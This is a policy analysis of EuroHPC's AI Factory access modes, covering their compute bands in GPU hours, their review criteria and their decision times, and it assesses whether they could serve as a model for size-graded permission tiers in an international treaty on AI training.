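# EuroHPC AI Factory access modes as a model for graded permissions to train AI

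## EuroHPC's AI Factories and the idea of permission by size

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a European Union body that buys supercomputers together with European countries and gives researchers, public authorities and companies time on them. Companies that want to develop AI on these machines apply through one of three standing calls, which the JU calls access modes. The level of review increases with the amount of computing requested. Small requests get a quick check in order of arrival, while large ones go to a panel of experts.

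Some proposals for an international agreement on AI similarly tie permission to size. The draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, would leave small training runs alone, require approval for larger ones and ban the largest. (A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data.) EuroHPC's system, which gives small computing requests a quick check and large ones a full review, might serve as a pattern for such a treaty. EuroHPC built its access modes to share out scarce machines, and no known treaty text cites them, so the comparison is an analysis rather than an official plan. The comparison is worth trying because EuroHPC already sorts real applications by size, which no AI treaty authority has yet had to do.

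### The Joint Undertaking and its board

The JU was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. It now operates under Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, which keeps it in existence until the end of 2033. By January 2026 it had procured 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). One of them, JUPITER in Germany, was among the ten most powerful in the world in November 2026 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

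A Governing Board runs the JU. The European Commission, on behalf of the Union, and each Participating State send one representative each. EuroHPC JU's slide deck *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 37 Participating States as of March 2026. Some, such as Norway and Iceland, are outside the EU. The slides also put three Private Members, which are industry bodies, on the Board, but under the JU's statutes their chairs are observers who may join the discussion but not vote.

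The Board first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it votes, and the Commission holds half of the voting rights as a single block. The states divide the other half, equally for some subjects and by population or money paid in for others. Under each formula, a decision needs the Commission's vote and substantial support from the states, so the Commission can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. That works inside the EU, where the members have already agreed to a common executive. Rival powers seem unlikely to give one member of a treaty body the same position.

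### What an AI Factory is

An AI Factory is a EuroHPC-backed centre that combines an AI-capable supercomputer with data, training and expert support. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024), which became Regulation 2024/1732, provides the legal definition. A factory must have a supercomputer for AI, or an AI section of a general one, with a data centre attached, and must attract people who know how to use such machines for AI. An existing hosting entity (the national centre that operates a EuroHPC supercomputer) could apply to become an AI Factory if it showed that its machine had enough computing power to train large general-purpose models.

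EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI Factories and 13 Antennas, and these numbers have not changed since January 2026. An Antenna is a local hub that works with one of the factories and helps users in its country access EuroHPC machines. Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom each have one. The first cohort had 13 factories, and six more joined in October 2025. In March 2026, the JU still expected factories and Antennas to become operational gradually over the year.

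The largest factories should have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each, which is a lot for a public research machine but modest by the standards of the leading AI companies. The Council of the European Union wrote in the preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) that even the most advanced factories would develop "mainly middle-range AI models". The think tank Interface had come to much the same view a few months earlier in *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), which compared JUPITER's 24,000 AI chips with the 200,000 in Colossus, the machine of the American company xAI. The report also noted that developers had used JUPITER and LUMI, its Finnish counterpart, to train a language model with more than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The JU's reviewers therefore deal with real training runs, but they rarely have occasion to judge the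 very largest, which are the ones a treaty would ban.

The EU wants to close that gap. The 2026 regulation, in force since 20 January, added AI gigafactories to the JU's tasks, which the JU describes as sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for seven of them (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). European policy here aims to make larger training runs possible and does not prohibit any run for its size alone.

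### Why the access modes exist

In her State of the Union address of September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to open the Union's supercomputers to European startups working on trustworthy AI. The Commission proposed the legal change this required in January 2024, and the Council adopted it that June. On 25 July, the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking added AI Factories to the work programme. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024) describes these steps.

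The 2024 regulation required the Board to write special access conditions for the AI machines, with dedicated access for startups and for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Those conditions belong in the JU's access policy, which turns the regulation into calls for applications. On 10 April 2025 EuroCC, a network of national supercomputing competence centres, announced in *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025) that the JU had just added new access modes to the policy. The industrial modes, from smallest to largest, are Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. A separate mode, AI for Science, is for academic and public-sector users and for companies in EU-funded research projects.

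EuroHPC already graded access by size before it introduced the AI modes. Its older modes for classical supercomputing, such as climate or engineering simulations, range from small test allocations, which users receive two weeks after a cut-off date, to an "Extreme Scale" mode with six months of peer review. The AI modes are also graded by size but have shorter waits. Although the 2021 regulation makes peer review the guiding principle for free access, Playground and Fast Lane are first-come, first-served. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU described the purpose as "streamlined fast access to computing resources with minimal administrative overhead" for startups, scale-ups and SMEs.

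This is an odd starting point for a safety regime, whose drafters would accept some overhead to catch dangerous projects. The JU has reason to look harder at a big request because it takes more machine time away from other users. That is a separate concern from whether the resulting model might be dangerous, for which size is at best a rough proxy.

Since 2024, the law has applied one test of substance to proposals for the AI machines, which must be for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values. This condition applies equally to a ten-person startup's first experiment and to the largest award, so it does not grade permission by size. The 2021 regulation also directed EuroHPC machines towards civilian applications, but the Council removed those words in 2026.

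### Whose machine time the modes cover

The JU allocates only the Union's share of the time on its own supercomputers, and that share depends on how much the Union paid. It is capped at 50% on the most powerful machines and those built for AI, and at 35% on mid-range machines. The rest belongs to the country that hosts the machine, or to the group of countries that paid for it together.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (slides, June 2025) caps industrial AI at 30% of the Union's share and AI for Science at 25%. On an AI supercomputer where the Union holds the full half, the three industrial modes together can account for at most 15% of the machine's time (30% of 50%), and AI for Science for at most 12.5%. On a mid-range machine, the industrial limit falls to 10.5%.

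Computing time is also available outside these modes. At the Union's request, the JU's Executive Director must grant direct access for emergencies and for cases the Union considers essential to its security and defence. Commercial users can buy a limited share of the Union's computing time at market prices. A company that the JU turns down can also ask the host country or rent chips from a cloud provider. A refusal from EuroHPC covers only its share of the machines and leaves the applicant free to train the same model elsewhere, whereas a refusal under a treaty would have to bind every data centre within the treaty's reach.

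### GPU hours and FLOP

The JU counts industrial allocations in GPU hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine in Barcelona, had 4,480 GPUs in its accelerated section when Interface described it in 2025. Reserving all of them for one hour would use 4,480 GPU hours, the same as reserving one GPU for a little over six months.

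Treaty drafters tend to measure training runs in FLOP (floating-point operations), the arithmetic steps a run performs from start to finish. Converting GPU hours to FLOP requires an assumption about the chips' actual speed. Suppose each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a round figure for illustration. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, one GPU performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the 4,480 GPU hours in Barcelona come to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

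That result depends on the assumed speed. If inefficient software leaves the chips idle half the time, the same reservation produces half as many FLOP, and a newer chip might produce several times more. GPU hours measure how much of the shared pool a user has taken, which is what the JU needs to know. A treaty authority would need to know how much computation went into the model, and a fixed GPU-hour limit would allow more of it with each new generation of hardware.

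Readers can also confuse "flops" with "FLOP". In the 2021 regulation, "flops" means operations per second, the speed of a machine. A treaty limit in FLOP is a total number of operations, which even a slow machine can reach if it runs for long enough.

### Four answers to a proposed training run

A developer planning a training run could get one of four answers under a treaty. The labels below are working terms for this comparison; EuroHPC does not use them.

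| Tier | What the developer must do first | What happens if the authority does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Nothing | Training goes ahead |
| Notified | Report the run | Training goes ahead |
| Authorised | Apply and wait for explicit approval | Training does not start |
| Prohibited | No application is possible | Training may not take place |

In both middle tiers, the developer sends the authority a description of the run, but the legal effect differs. After a notification, the developer may proceed, and an authority that objects has to step in, perhaps after training has started. In the authorised tier, the developer has to make the case for the run and cannot start until the authority agrees. Some notification schemes add a waiting period before the work may begin, but they are still notification schemes if the developer can go ahead once the period ends without a reply.

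Notification and authorisation differ most when the authority falls behind. Suppose it receives 200 filings in a month and has the staff to read 50. If the filings are notifications, 150 training runs go ahead unread, which reduces safety. If they are applications for approval, 150 developers wait, including many whose projects are harmless. They will complain, and the authority may then feel pressure to approve in haste.

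Authorisation also differs from prohibition in that a developer who is refused can improve its safeguards and reapply. In the prohibited tier, no developer can get permission, whatever its merits.

One article of the 2026 gigafactory rules requires both reporting and approval. By 31 January each year, the entity that hosts a gigafactory must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the Union's time in the previous year. This duty does not require anyone to approve that use in advance. But operators need what the Council of the European Union called "explicit prior approval" to sign an access agreement with an organisation from outside the EU that might raise security concerns. That approval comes from a public governance body on which the Commission and the paying states sit. The Council reserved prior approval for the few decisions it would find hard to undo.

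## Who can apply and how much computing each mode offers

Applicants have to find the right call before anyone assesses the merits of their project. The choice depends first on the type of organisation and where it is based, and then on how much computing it needs. Treaty drafters such as MIRI start with the amount of computing.

According to slides from the Austrian computing centre VSC, applicants read the conditions and decide for themselves which mode to apply for, and the JU then checks that they are eligible.

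### Companies and research bodies

Only applicants from industry can use Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. Universities, research institutes and public authorities have to use AI for Science. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) describes that mode as support for research that relies on AI models, including large language models. A company can also apply for it, but only if it belongs to a research project funded by an EU programme such as Horizon Europe (the Union's main research fund) or the Digital Europe Programme. The JU directs other companies to the industrial modes.

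The industrial modes are free for AI startups and SMEs that want to innovate, while other industrial users can buy pay-per-use commercial access, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million.

The rules for larger companies are less clear. EuroHPC JU offers Playground to "industry users" in general, and its FAQ describes time awarded through its calls as free, without limiting this to small firms. A large company can probably apply, but a free award is not guaranteed.

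Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a listing on a grant-search site that copies the JU's call, puts the commercial value of a Large Scale award at roughly $150,000 to more than $15 million. The lower figure works out to $3 per GPU hour.

### Where the applicant is based

According to EuroHPC JU, the industrial modes are open to users in EU member states and in countries associated with the research programme Horizon 2020, its successor Horizon Europe, or Digital Europe. An associated country has an agreement with the EU that lets its organisations take part. For supercomputers acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories. These include the 27 EU members, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia, but not the United States or China.

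Whether an applicant from outside the EU is eligible depends on the machine's age as well as the applicant's country, because the rule is partly based on how the machine was funded. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that for machines acquired after 2020, a country outside the EU must be associated with Digital Europe or Horizon Europe. On the same page, the JU explains that British applicants are eligible because Horizon 2020 helped to fund several of the older machines.

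A treaty could not use this rule, because it would free companies in countries outside the treaty from a restriction, whereas under EuroHPC companies in outside countries lose a benefit. One of the companies left out of a treaty may be the developer it most needs to reach.

An applicant who does not fit the JU's modes may still get time on the same machine through a national scheme. BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access* lists three for MareNostrum 5. The Spanish Supercomputing Network runs competitive calls with three access periods a year, and the research agencies of Turkey and Portugal run their own calls. Portugal's InovIA programme also gives the country's startups and SMEs free computing time on MareNostrum 5. Two teams could therefore run similar jobs on the Barcelona machine after going through different checks.

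### The size bands

For companies, the main dividing line is 50,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* covers requests up to that amount, and its *AI Factories Access Calls* assigns larger requests to Large Scale. The finer limits in the table come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, slides that the Czech national supercomputing centre prepared in autumn 2025.

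| Mode | Users | Minimum | Maximum | Duration | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies, mainly SMEs, startups and beginners | Sources differ | 5,000 GPU hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | One |
| Fast Lane | SMEs and startups that already know supercomputers | 10,000 GPU hours | 50,000 GPU hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | One |
| Large Scale | Companies with demanding projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours | Depends on the machine | 3, 6 or 12 months | No limit stated in the call |
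| AI for Science | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects | 20,000 node hours | 90,000 node hours | 6 months | No limit stated in the call |

A Playground award of 5,000 GPU hours can run eight GPUs continuously for 26 days. A full Fast Lane award can run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. If a company could reserve all 4,480 GPUs that Interface counted in MareNostrum 5, it would use up that Fast Lane award in a little over 11 hours.

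The lower limits are less certain than the upper ones. IT4Innovations' slides list Playground as a fixed award of 5,000 GPU hours, but its web page *Get access to services and infrastructure of the AI Factory* lists "up to" that amount. Both give 10,000 GPU hours as the Fast Lane minimum, whereas the JU's own Fast Lane call gives only the maximum.

If 10,000 is right, a company that needs 7,000 GPU hours falls between two modes and has to trim its project or ask for more than it needs. This is a minor nuisance for the JU. In a treaty, a gap between two tiers would leave some training runs with no rule, so the drafters would have to make each tier begin where the one below it ends. The JU does this at 50,000 GPU hours, with one mode offering "up to" that amount and the next offering "more than" it.

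The smaller modes, Playground and Fast Lane, limit each project to one system, so a company cannot split a project between, say, Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) presents Playground as a way to start without lengthy procedures. Using one machine helps with that because only one AI Factory has to set up and support the user.

### The moving ceiling on Large Scale

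Large Scale has had at least two published ceilings. In autumn 2025, IT4Innovations put the limit at 2,400,000 GPU hours. In 2026 the JU's call, as Granted reproduces it, allowed up to 4,644,864 GPU hours per proposal on the accelerated section of MareNostrum 5. The JU's official overview of its calls confirms the minimum of 50,000 GPU hours and the one-year limit but gives no ceiling, so this report relies on Granted's copy for the higher figure.

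These numbers may not be directly comparable, because IT4Innovations gave one limit for the whole mode, while the later figure applies to one machine. The JU may have nearly doubled the limit within months, or it may have replaced a common limit with a separate one for each machine. Either way, an applicant in 2026 has to look up the limit for the machine it wants.

There is also a monthly limit, which on MareNostrum 5 is 339,000 GPU hours. That is enough to run about 470 GPUs around the clock. The JU tells applicants to divide their total request by the monthly limit to find the shortest possible project, and it works through the largest request as an example:

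4,644,864 ÷ 339,000 ≈ 13.7 months

The JU gives the answer as 12 months, which is also the longest award available. But at the limit of 339,000 GPU hours a month, a project can use only 4,068,000 in that time. Unless the JU relaxes the monthly limit, no project can use the last 577,000 or so GPU hours of the advertised maximum.

Even so, the ceiling is high for a shared machine. MareNostrum 5's 4,480 GPUs would supply about 39 million GPU hours if they ran all year without a break, so an award at the ceiling would take nearly 12% of the total. That is about four-fifths of the 15% open to all industrial users combined on a machine in which the Union holds a half share. No such award was available on MareNostrum 5 when Granted copied the call, because the JU had closed the machine to new awards.

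A ceiling of this kind depends on the size of the machine and how many others want to use it. In January 2026, an AI upgrade for MareNostrum 5 was in procurement, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). Once the new chips arrive, the JU could allow larger awards without taking more computing time from other users. By contrast, a treaty's upper limit would have to hold no matter how many chips the world added, because it would be meant to prevent certain training runs.

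### Node hours and GPU hours

The research band is larger than it looks next to the industrial ones because it is measured in node hours. A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, and a node hour is one whole node reserved for one hour. Each node in the GPU section of a machine holds several GPUs. JUPITER has four per node, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *JUPITER and its AI Factory*. Across the eight machines fully operational in January 2026, EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 GPU nodes, an average of just under four per node.

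At four GPUs per node, the AI for Science range of 20,000 to 90,000 node hours equals 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours. The smallest of these awards is larger than any Fast Lane award, but the largest is less than a sixth of the 2.4 million GPU hours that IT4Innovations gave as the limit for Large Scale.

The factor of four is only a rule of thumb. EuroHPC's machines also have 15,597 nodes with only CPUs, and an hour on one of those provides no GPU hours. The GPUs also differ, with some machines using Nvidia's older A100 chips and others its newer Hopper generation.

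IT4Innovations gives the research band as 20,000 to 90,000 GPU hours on its website, but its own slides and the JU's call use node hours. The website is almost certainly wrong, and a researcher who relied on it would plan for about a quarter of the computing on offer. A similar mistake in a treaty could put a training run in the wrong tier, which is a good reason for the treaty to define one unit and use it throughout.

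### The same project from a startup and a university

Now that the units match, we can trace the same project through both routes. The table assumes four GPUs per node and an applicant who wants a single award.

| Computing needed | A startup's route | A university's route |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 GPU hours (10,000 node hours) | Fast Lane | Below the AI for Science minimum |
| 100,000 GPU hours (25,000 node hours) | Large Scale, for up to 12 months | AI for Science, for 6 months |
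| 1,000,000 GPU hours (250,000 node hours) | Large Scale, if the machine's limits allow | Above the AI for Science maximum |

The startup's request for 40,000 GPU hours gets a quick check, with requests handled in order of arrival. The university lab has no AI mode of the right size. EuroHPC's older Development mode gives researchers time to write and improve their code, but according to IT4Innovations, it offers at most 4,500 node hours. The lab could ask for twice the computing it needs, though it would be odd for an allocation system to encourage that, or it could try a national scheme.

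Both applicants have a suitable mode at 100,000 GPU hours and face expert review, though on different criteria. The startup can spread its work over a year, while the university has six months. Under an earlier call for AI and data-intensive applications, EuroHPC JU gave researchers a full year.

A university that wants a million GPU hours needs more than the AI for Science mode offers. EuroHPC's Regular and Extreme Scale modes offer up to 1.8 million and 3 million node hours respectively, but IT4Innovations lists them under traditional supercomputing, and reviewing applications takes months.

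The JU makes this distinction because the law required it to provide dedicated access for startups and SMEs, and researchers already had several modes of their own. A treaty authority would find such a distinction much harder to justify. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and a lighter rule for one type of developer would give the others a reason to look like that type. EuroHPC's boundary is easy to cross, since a company can enter the research route by joining an EU-funded project. That does little harm on a shared supercomputer, but under a treaty it could turn a research exemption into a way around the limits.

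A treaty might still treat developers differently for a better reason, such as how well they protect their models from theft. But that would require evidence about each developer, and an organisation's legal form provides very little.

### A startup moves up the scale

A hypothetical startup in Lisbon has eight employees, makes software for reading insurance claims in Portuguese, and has never used a supercomputer. It qualifies as an SME in an EU country, so all three industrial modes are open to it free of charge.

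The startup starts with Playground and asks for 5,000 GPU hours on Leonardo for two months. BSC AI Factory recommends this mode for short tests and trying out tools. Four GPUs running continuously would use up the award in 52 days. In that time, the startup tests an openly available language model on a sample of claims, fixes its own code and measures how quickly the model trains.

The startup uses those measurements to plan the next step, which is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the company's own data. It estimates that this will take 32 GPUs about 1,000 hours, or 32,000 GPU hours. It applies to Fast Lane for 40,000 GPU hours, to leave room for failed runs, and chooses the full three months. No expert panel has reviewed either application.

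The fine-tuned model sells well, and the startup decides to train a model of its own from scratch. It expects to need 256 GPUs for 100 days:

256 × 100 × 24 = 614,400 GPU hours

This is a Large Scale project. A three-month award would be too short for a run of 100 days, so the startup asks for six months. The run would use about 184,000 GPU hours every 30 days, which is well within the monthly limit for MareNostrum 5, though that machine is not taking new projects. A panel now examines the proposal, and the startup can show the panel results from its two earlier awards.

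The bands sort requests by size, and the calls do not require the startup to take these steps in order. Granted advises applicants to begin with Playground and use the test results in a Large Scale proposal, but a company that already had good measurements from a commercial cloud could go straight to the largest mode.

The startup would receive 659,400 GPU hours over the three awards. Two of its three applications would get only the quick check, but they would account for just 7% of the computing. The experts would review the third, which covers the other 93%.

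## What reviewers check in each mode

In every mode, reviewers check that the applicant is eligible and that the project can run on the chosen machine. Playground and Fast Lane applications need only pass these two checks. For Large Scale and AI for Science, experts also judge whether the project deserves the computing time. The table is based on slides by IT4Innovations that give the grounds for a decision in each mode.

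| Mode | Basic checks | Merit criteria | Who judges merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Eligibility and technical feasibility | None | Nobody |
| Fast Lane | Eligibility and technical feasibility | None | Nobody |
| Large Scale | Eligibility and technical feasibility | Innovation; impact | AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group |
| AI for Science | Eligibility and technical feasibility | Excellence; innovation and impact; quality of implementation | AI experts and technical experts |

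EuroHPC's older modes for classical supercomputing work the same way. EuroHPC grants the small awards for testing and writing code on technical feasibility alone. For the Regular and Extreme Scale modes, it also applies the three criteria used in AI for Science.

Merit review came to EuroHPC from academic science. PRACE, a European partnership, had run competitive peer review since 2010 for researchers who wanted time on large machines. According to EuroHPC JU, PRACE also ran peer review for the first EuroHPC supercomputers until the JU took over at the end of 2022. Peer reviewers in that tradition look for good science and sensible use of an expensive machine.

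### Playground and Fast Lane

A Playground applicant submits a brief application explaining why the project fits the call. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, all the information goes into an online form. Reviewers then have at most two working days for the eligibility and technical checks, and EuroHPC JU promises "no competitive selection process".

The eligibility check would confirm that the Lisbon startup is a company based in an eligible country. The technical check would establish whether its software can run on Leonardo. The JU's call does not list the technical questions, but hardware compatibility is an obvious one. LUMI uses AMD GPUs, while the other EuroHPC machines with GPUs use Nvidia's. Software written for one brand often needs changes before it runs on the other.

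Fast Lane applicants go through the same two checks but have more to explain. Bayern Innovativ, the innovation agency of the German state of Bavaria, says they must clearly demonstrate their requirements. The startup wants 40,000 GPU hours, so it should be able to show why 15,000 would not be enough. Its measurements from Playground would help.

Neither mode lets reviewers refuse a project for being unoriginal. A company building a customer service chatbot has the same claim to computing time as one with a new training method. Refusals should therefore depend on facts that applicants can check beforehand, such as their country or the type of chip their software needs.

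Companies used to face a stricter review for awards of this size. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), which covered both startups and public bodies, two independent experts read every proposal that passed the basic checks. The smallest award was 7,100 node hours on Vega, a machine in Slovenia, or about 28,000 GPU hours at four GPUs per node. A startup can now request that amount through Fast Lane without any expert judging the merit of its project.

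In effect, the JU raised the threshold at which companies face merit review to 50,000 GPU hours. It did this to speed up access, not because of any finding about the risks of AI. Companies tired of waiting could put similar pressure on the thresholds in a treaty.

### Large Scale

The AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group selects Large Scale projects. In its slides, EuroHPC JU calls the group a "panel of experts" but does not list its members. Later slides by Pelegrin (2026) put the group's name beside all three industrial modes. This is probably shorthand, because the Playground call rules out competitive selection and IT4Innovations gives the group a role only in Large Scale.

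The group judges innovation and impact. To apply to train its own model, the Lisbon startup would have to show that the model offers something existing ones do not and would benefit insurers or their customers. A sound but routine project could fail this review, though it would have passed in Fast Lane.

IT4Innovations lists quality of implementation as a criterion for AI for Science but not for Large Scale, which is surprising because Large Scale awards can be far bigger. The technical check should show whether the startup's software will run. That is a separate question from whether eight people can manage a 100-day training run, which the group may still consider under impact, since a failed project would have no impact.

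It is also unclear from the JU's slides whether the group ranks proposals against each other or approves all those above a fixed standard. Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month, and the group evaluates proposals after each one, so it could compare applications that arrive in the same fortnight.

At EuroHPC, the Governing Board sometimes has to approve the proposals that experts select. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* includes an April 2026 decision in which the Board, made up of the Commission and the Participating States, approved the proposals selected for Extreme Scale, the largest mode for classical supercomputing. A treaty body could also require governments to approve its largest permitted runs, or it could leave the final decision to experts. Government approval would carry more political weight, but it would also give each government a chance to hold up a rival's project.

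### AI for Science

Researchers face the fullest review. A technical review and an expert peer review both feed into the decision, according to EuroHPC JU, and the experts apply three criteria. The 2024 call for AI and data-intensive applications used the same three and explained them:

- **Excellence** is the quality and merit of the project.
- **Innovation and impact** covers how new the work is and what it could contribute.
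- **Quality and efficiency of the implementation** concerns the work plan, and whether the team can deliver the project with it.

The JU's web page for AI for Science gives no pass mark. In the 2024 call, experts scored each criterion from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total. The current mode may use different numbers.

| Excellence | Innovation and impact | Implementation | Total | Result |
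|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Fails, because the total is below 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | Fails, because one score is below 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Passes |

A proposal with a brilliant idea still failed if its work plan was poor, and so did a proposal that was barely adequate on every criterion. EuroHPC JU rejected proposals below the threshold even if computing time was available.

Many proposals could fail before an expert saw them. The JU's peer-review office first checked the online form and a separate document on the project's scope and plan. Applicants who used an outdated template for that document received an administrative rejection, but the office advised them to try again at a later cut-off. The hosting entity then judged whether the project was feasible on its machine, and a rejection there also ended the application.

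Proposals that passed received time in order of arrival. The 2024 call offered 25,000 node hours on MeluXina, in Luxembourg, which was enough for only one award. A proposal with 10 points could therefore receive all of that time ahead of one with 15 points that arrived a day later. AI for Science also awards time in order of arrival.

A treaty authority could use a pass mark as the JU does, but without making applicants compete with each other. Developers would know in advance what standard they had to meet, and their approval would not depend on who else applied that month. The JU has to choose between good projects because time on its machines is limited. A treaty authority would have to do so only if the treaty capped the total amount of training.

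IT4Innovations also advises applicants on peer review, including for the largest classical modes. It tells them to aim beyond the state of the art, show that their software performs well and tie the computing they request to scientific milestones. It also tells them to explain why they need a mode as large as Extreme Scale when Regular might do. That last point would work well in a treaty, whose authority could ask every developer near the upper limit why a smaller run would not be enough.

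### Projects that skip the evaluation

Some applicants can skip most of this review. In the industrial modes, winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, an EU programme that funds startups, pass "without further evaluation and have priority", according to EuroHPC JU. Applications from EU-funded research projects get the same treatment in AI for Science. In both cases, the JU relies on the earlier review, and the project can move ahead of others that applied sooner.

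The exemption for startups may not cover every winner of EIC Accelerator funding. The JU's slides refer to "EIC accelerator challenge awards", and the Accelerator's Challenges are competitions on set topics. On a strict reading, a startup that won funding through the Accelerator's open competition would still need the usual review.

In AI for Science, by contrast, the exemption could cover nearly every company. Companies are eligible only through an EU-funded research project, so a company that applies for that project's own work automatically meets the condition for the exemption. Peer review then applies mainly to universities and public bodies that have no EU grant for the work.

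The JU may have changed this rule since the slides were made in June 2025. Its web page for AI for Science describes technical review and expert peer review "of all proposals", with no exception for funded ones, though the page is short and may just omit the exemption. It is also unclear whether "without further evaluation" removes the technical check, since a hosting entity would presumably still want to know that the software runs.

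Relying on an earlier review makes sense when both bodies judge roughly the same thing. Experts who award an EU research grant have already considered whether the project is good science, so a second panel would repeat much of their work. But the grant experts may have seen little about the computing. For example, a startup could win EIC funding for a medical device and later request a million GPU hours for a model that its original application barely mentioned.

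A treaty might likewise accept a national regulator's approval in place of the international authority's. It would then have to ensure that the regulator had examined the same training run, at the same size, against the treaty's own standard. Otherwise a developer could obtain approval for a modest project at home and use it to avoid the authority's review of a much bigger one.

### Ethics, security and dangerous capabilities

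*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* makes the "trustworthy and ethical" test a condition of eligibility, so a proposal that fails it should not proceed, however innovative it is.

The regulation does not define "trustworthy" or "ethical". Its preamble refers to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but no article makes compliance with that Act a condition of access. Developers still have to obey the AI Act where it applies to them, but the regulation does not instruct the JU's reviewers to check whether they do.

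The JU presents the ethics condition differently across modes. The AI for Science call declares a focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", while the JU's web pages for Playground and Fast Lane and its FAQs on the AI Factories do not mention ethics. The FAQs refer applicants to the Terms of Reference (the detailed rules for each call) and the access policy, which could add questions. A Playground reviewer would still have to judge within two working days, from a brief application, whether a project is ethical.

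The same web pages contain no question about what a finished model might be able to do. Applicants do not have to estimate the FLOP in their training run, test for dangerous capabilities or explain how they will protect the model from theft. The 2024 regulation lets the Governing Board restrict, on security grounds, which companies take part as suppliers of the supercomputers, but it gives the Board no matching power over the models that users train.

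Military use has received more explicit attention. Applicants under the 2024 call had to commit "to not use the project results for military purposes", but the Council has since dropped the civilian-use wording from the JU's founding regulation. The EuroHPC JU FAQs now list three general commitments for AI Factory users: to acknowledge the JU in publications, to help with dissemination events and to submit a final report. None concerns military use, although the terms of a particular call may address it.

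The clearest rule on sanctions applied to paying customers. EuroHPC JU (2021) set out a commercial route that involved no peer review but was open only for civilian applications, and not to countries or persons under an EU embargo. In the free modes, the list of eligible countries excludes some of the same parties. But it does not exclude a sanctioned person who owns a company in France, so the JU has to rely on general EU sanctions law in such cases.

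Suppose the Lisbon startup instead proposes a model that finds security flaws in software. The company is eligible and its code runs on Leonardo. The project is new and would help businesses find their own flaws before criminals do, but criminals could also use the model to find other people's flaws. Of the checks that the JU describes publicly, only the ethics condition would give a reviewer a reason to object, and no question on the form would prompt the reviewer to consider the danger.

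That gap matters more because, under the 2024 regulation, the AI supercomputers are primarily for developing and testing large general-purpose models and new AI applications. Large general-purpose models would also receive the closest monitoring under a treaty based on size.

### Awards and refusals

Wood (2025) reported in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* that the JU had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021. That averages roughly 62,000 node hours per project and, through October 2025, about 50 awards a month.

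These totals combine all the access modes, from small code tests to Extreme Scale. Most of the period they cover was before the industrial AI modes opened in April 2025. Wood's figures leave out applications that the JU rejected, so they don't show what share passed or whether the Large Scale panel rejects more projects than the Fast Lane check.

A treaty authority would want those numbers for each tier. If nearly every application passed, the review might be too lenient, or developers might have learned to apply only when they were sure to qualify. To tell which, the authority would also need to record why it refused applications and how many developers withdrew or reduced their plans before a decision.

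## How quickly decisions come and what happens when capacity runs out

A company that asks for up to 50,000 GPU hours should have an answer within a week. For larger requests, the wait also depends on when the company applies, because the JU collects these requests and evaluates them after a cut-off date. The table gives the JU's promised times and, assuming it meets them, the longest wait for an applicant who just misses one 2026 cut-off and has to apply for the next.

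| Mode | Promised time | Cut-offs | Longest wait after missing a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 working days | None | Does not apply |
| Fast Lane | 4 working days | None | Does not apply |
| Large Scale | 10 working days after the cut-off | Usually two a month | 60 days |
| AI for Science | 1 month after the cut-off | About every two months | 93 days |
| Regular (classical computing) | 4 months after the cut-off | Two a year | About 9 months |
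| Extreme Scale (classical computing) | 6 months after the cut-off | Two a year | Nearly 12 months |

The cut-off dates come from Granted's copy of the Large Scale call and the JU's AI for Science call. For the classical modes, they come from LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers* and *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*.

Cut-offs let reviewers compare proposals. In the Regular mode, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, which it can do only once they are all in. Playground and Fast Lane reviewers don't rank applications, so they can start on each one as it arrives. A treaty authority that held every training run to a fixed standard could also review applications as they arrive, so developers would not have to wait for a cut-off.

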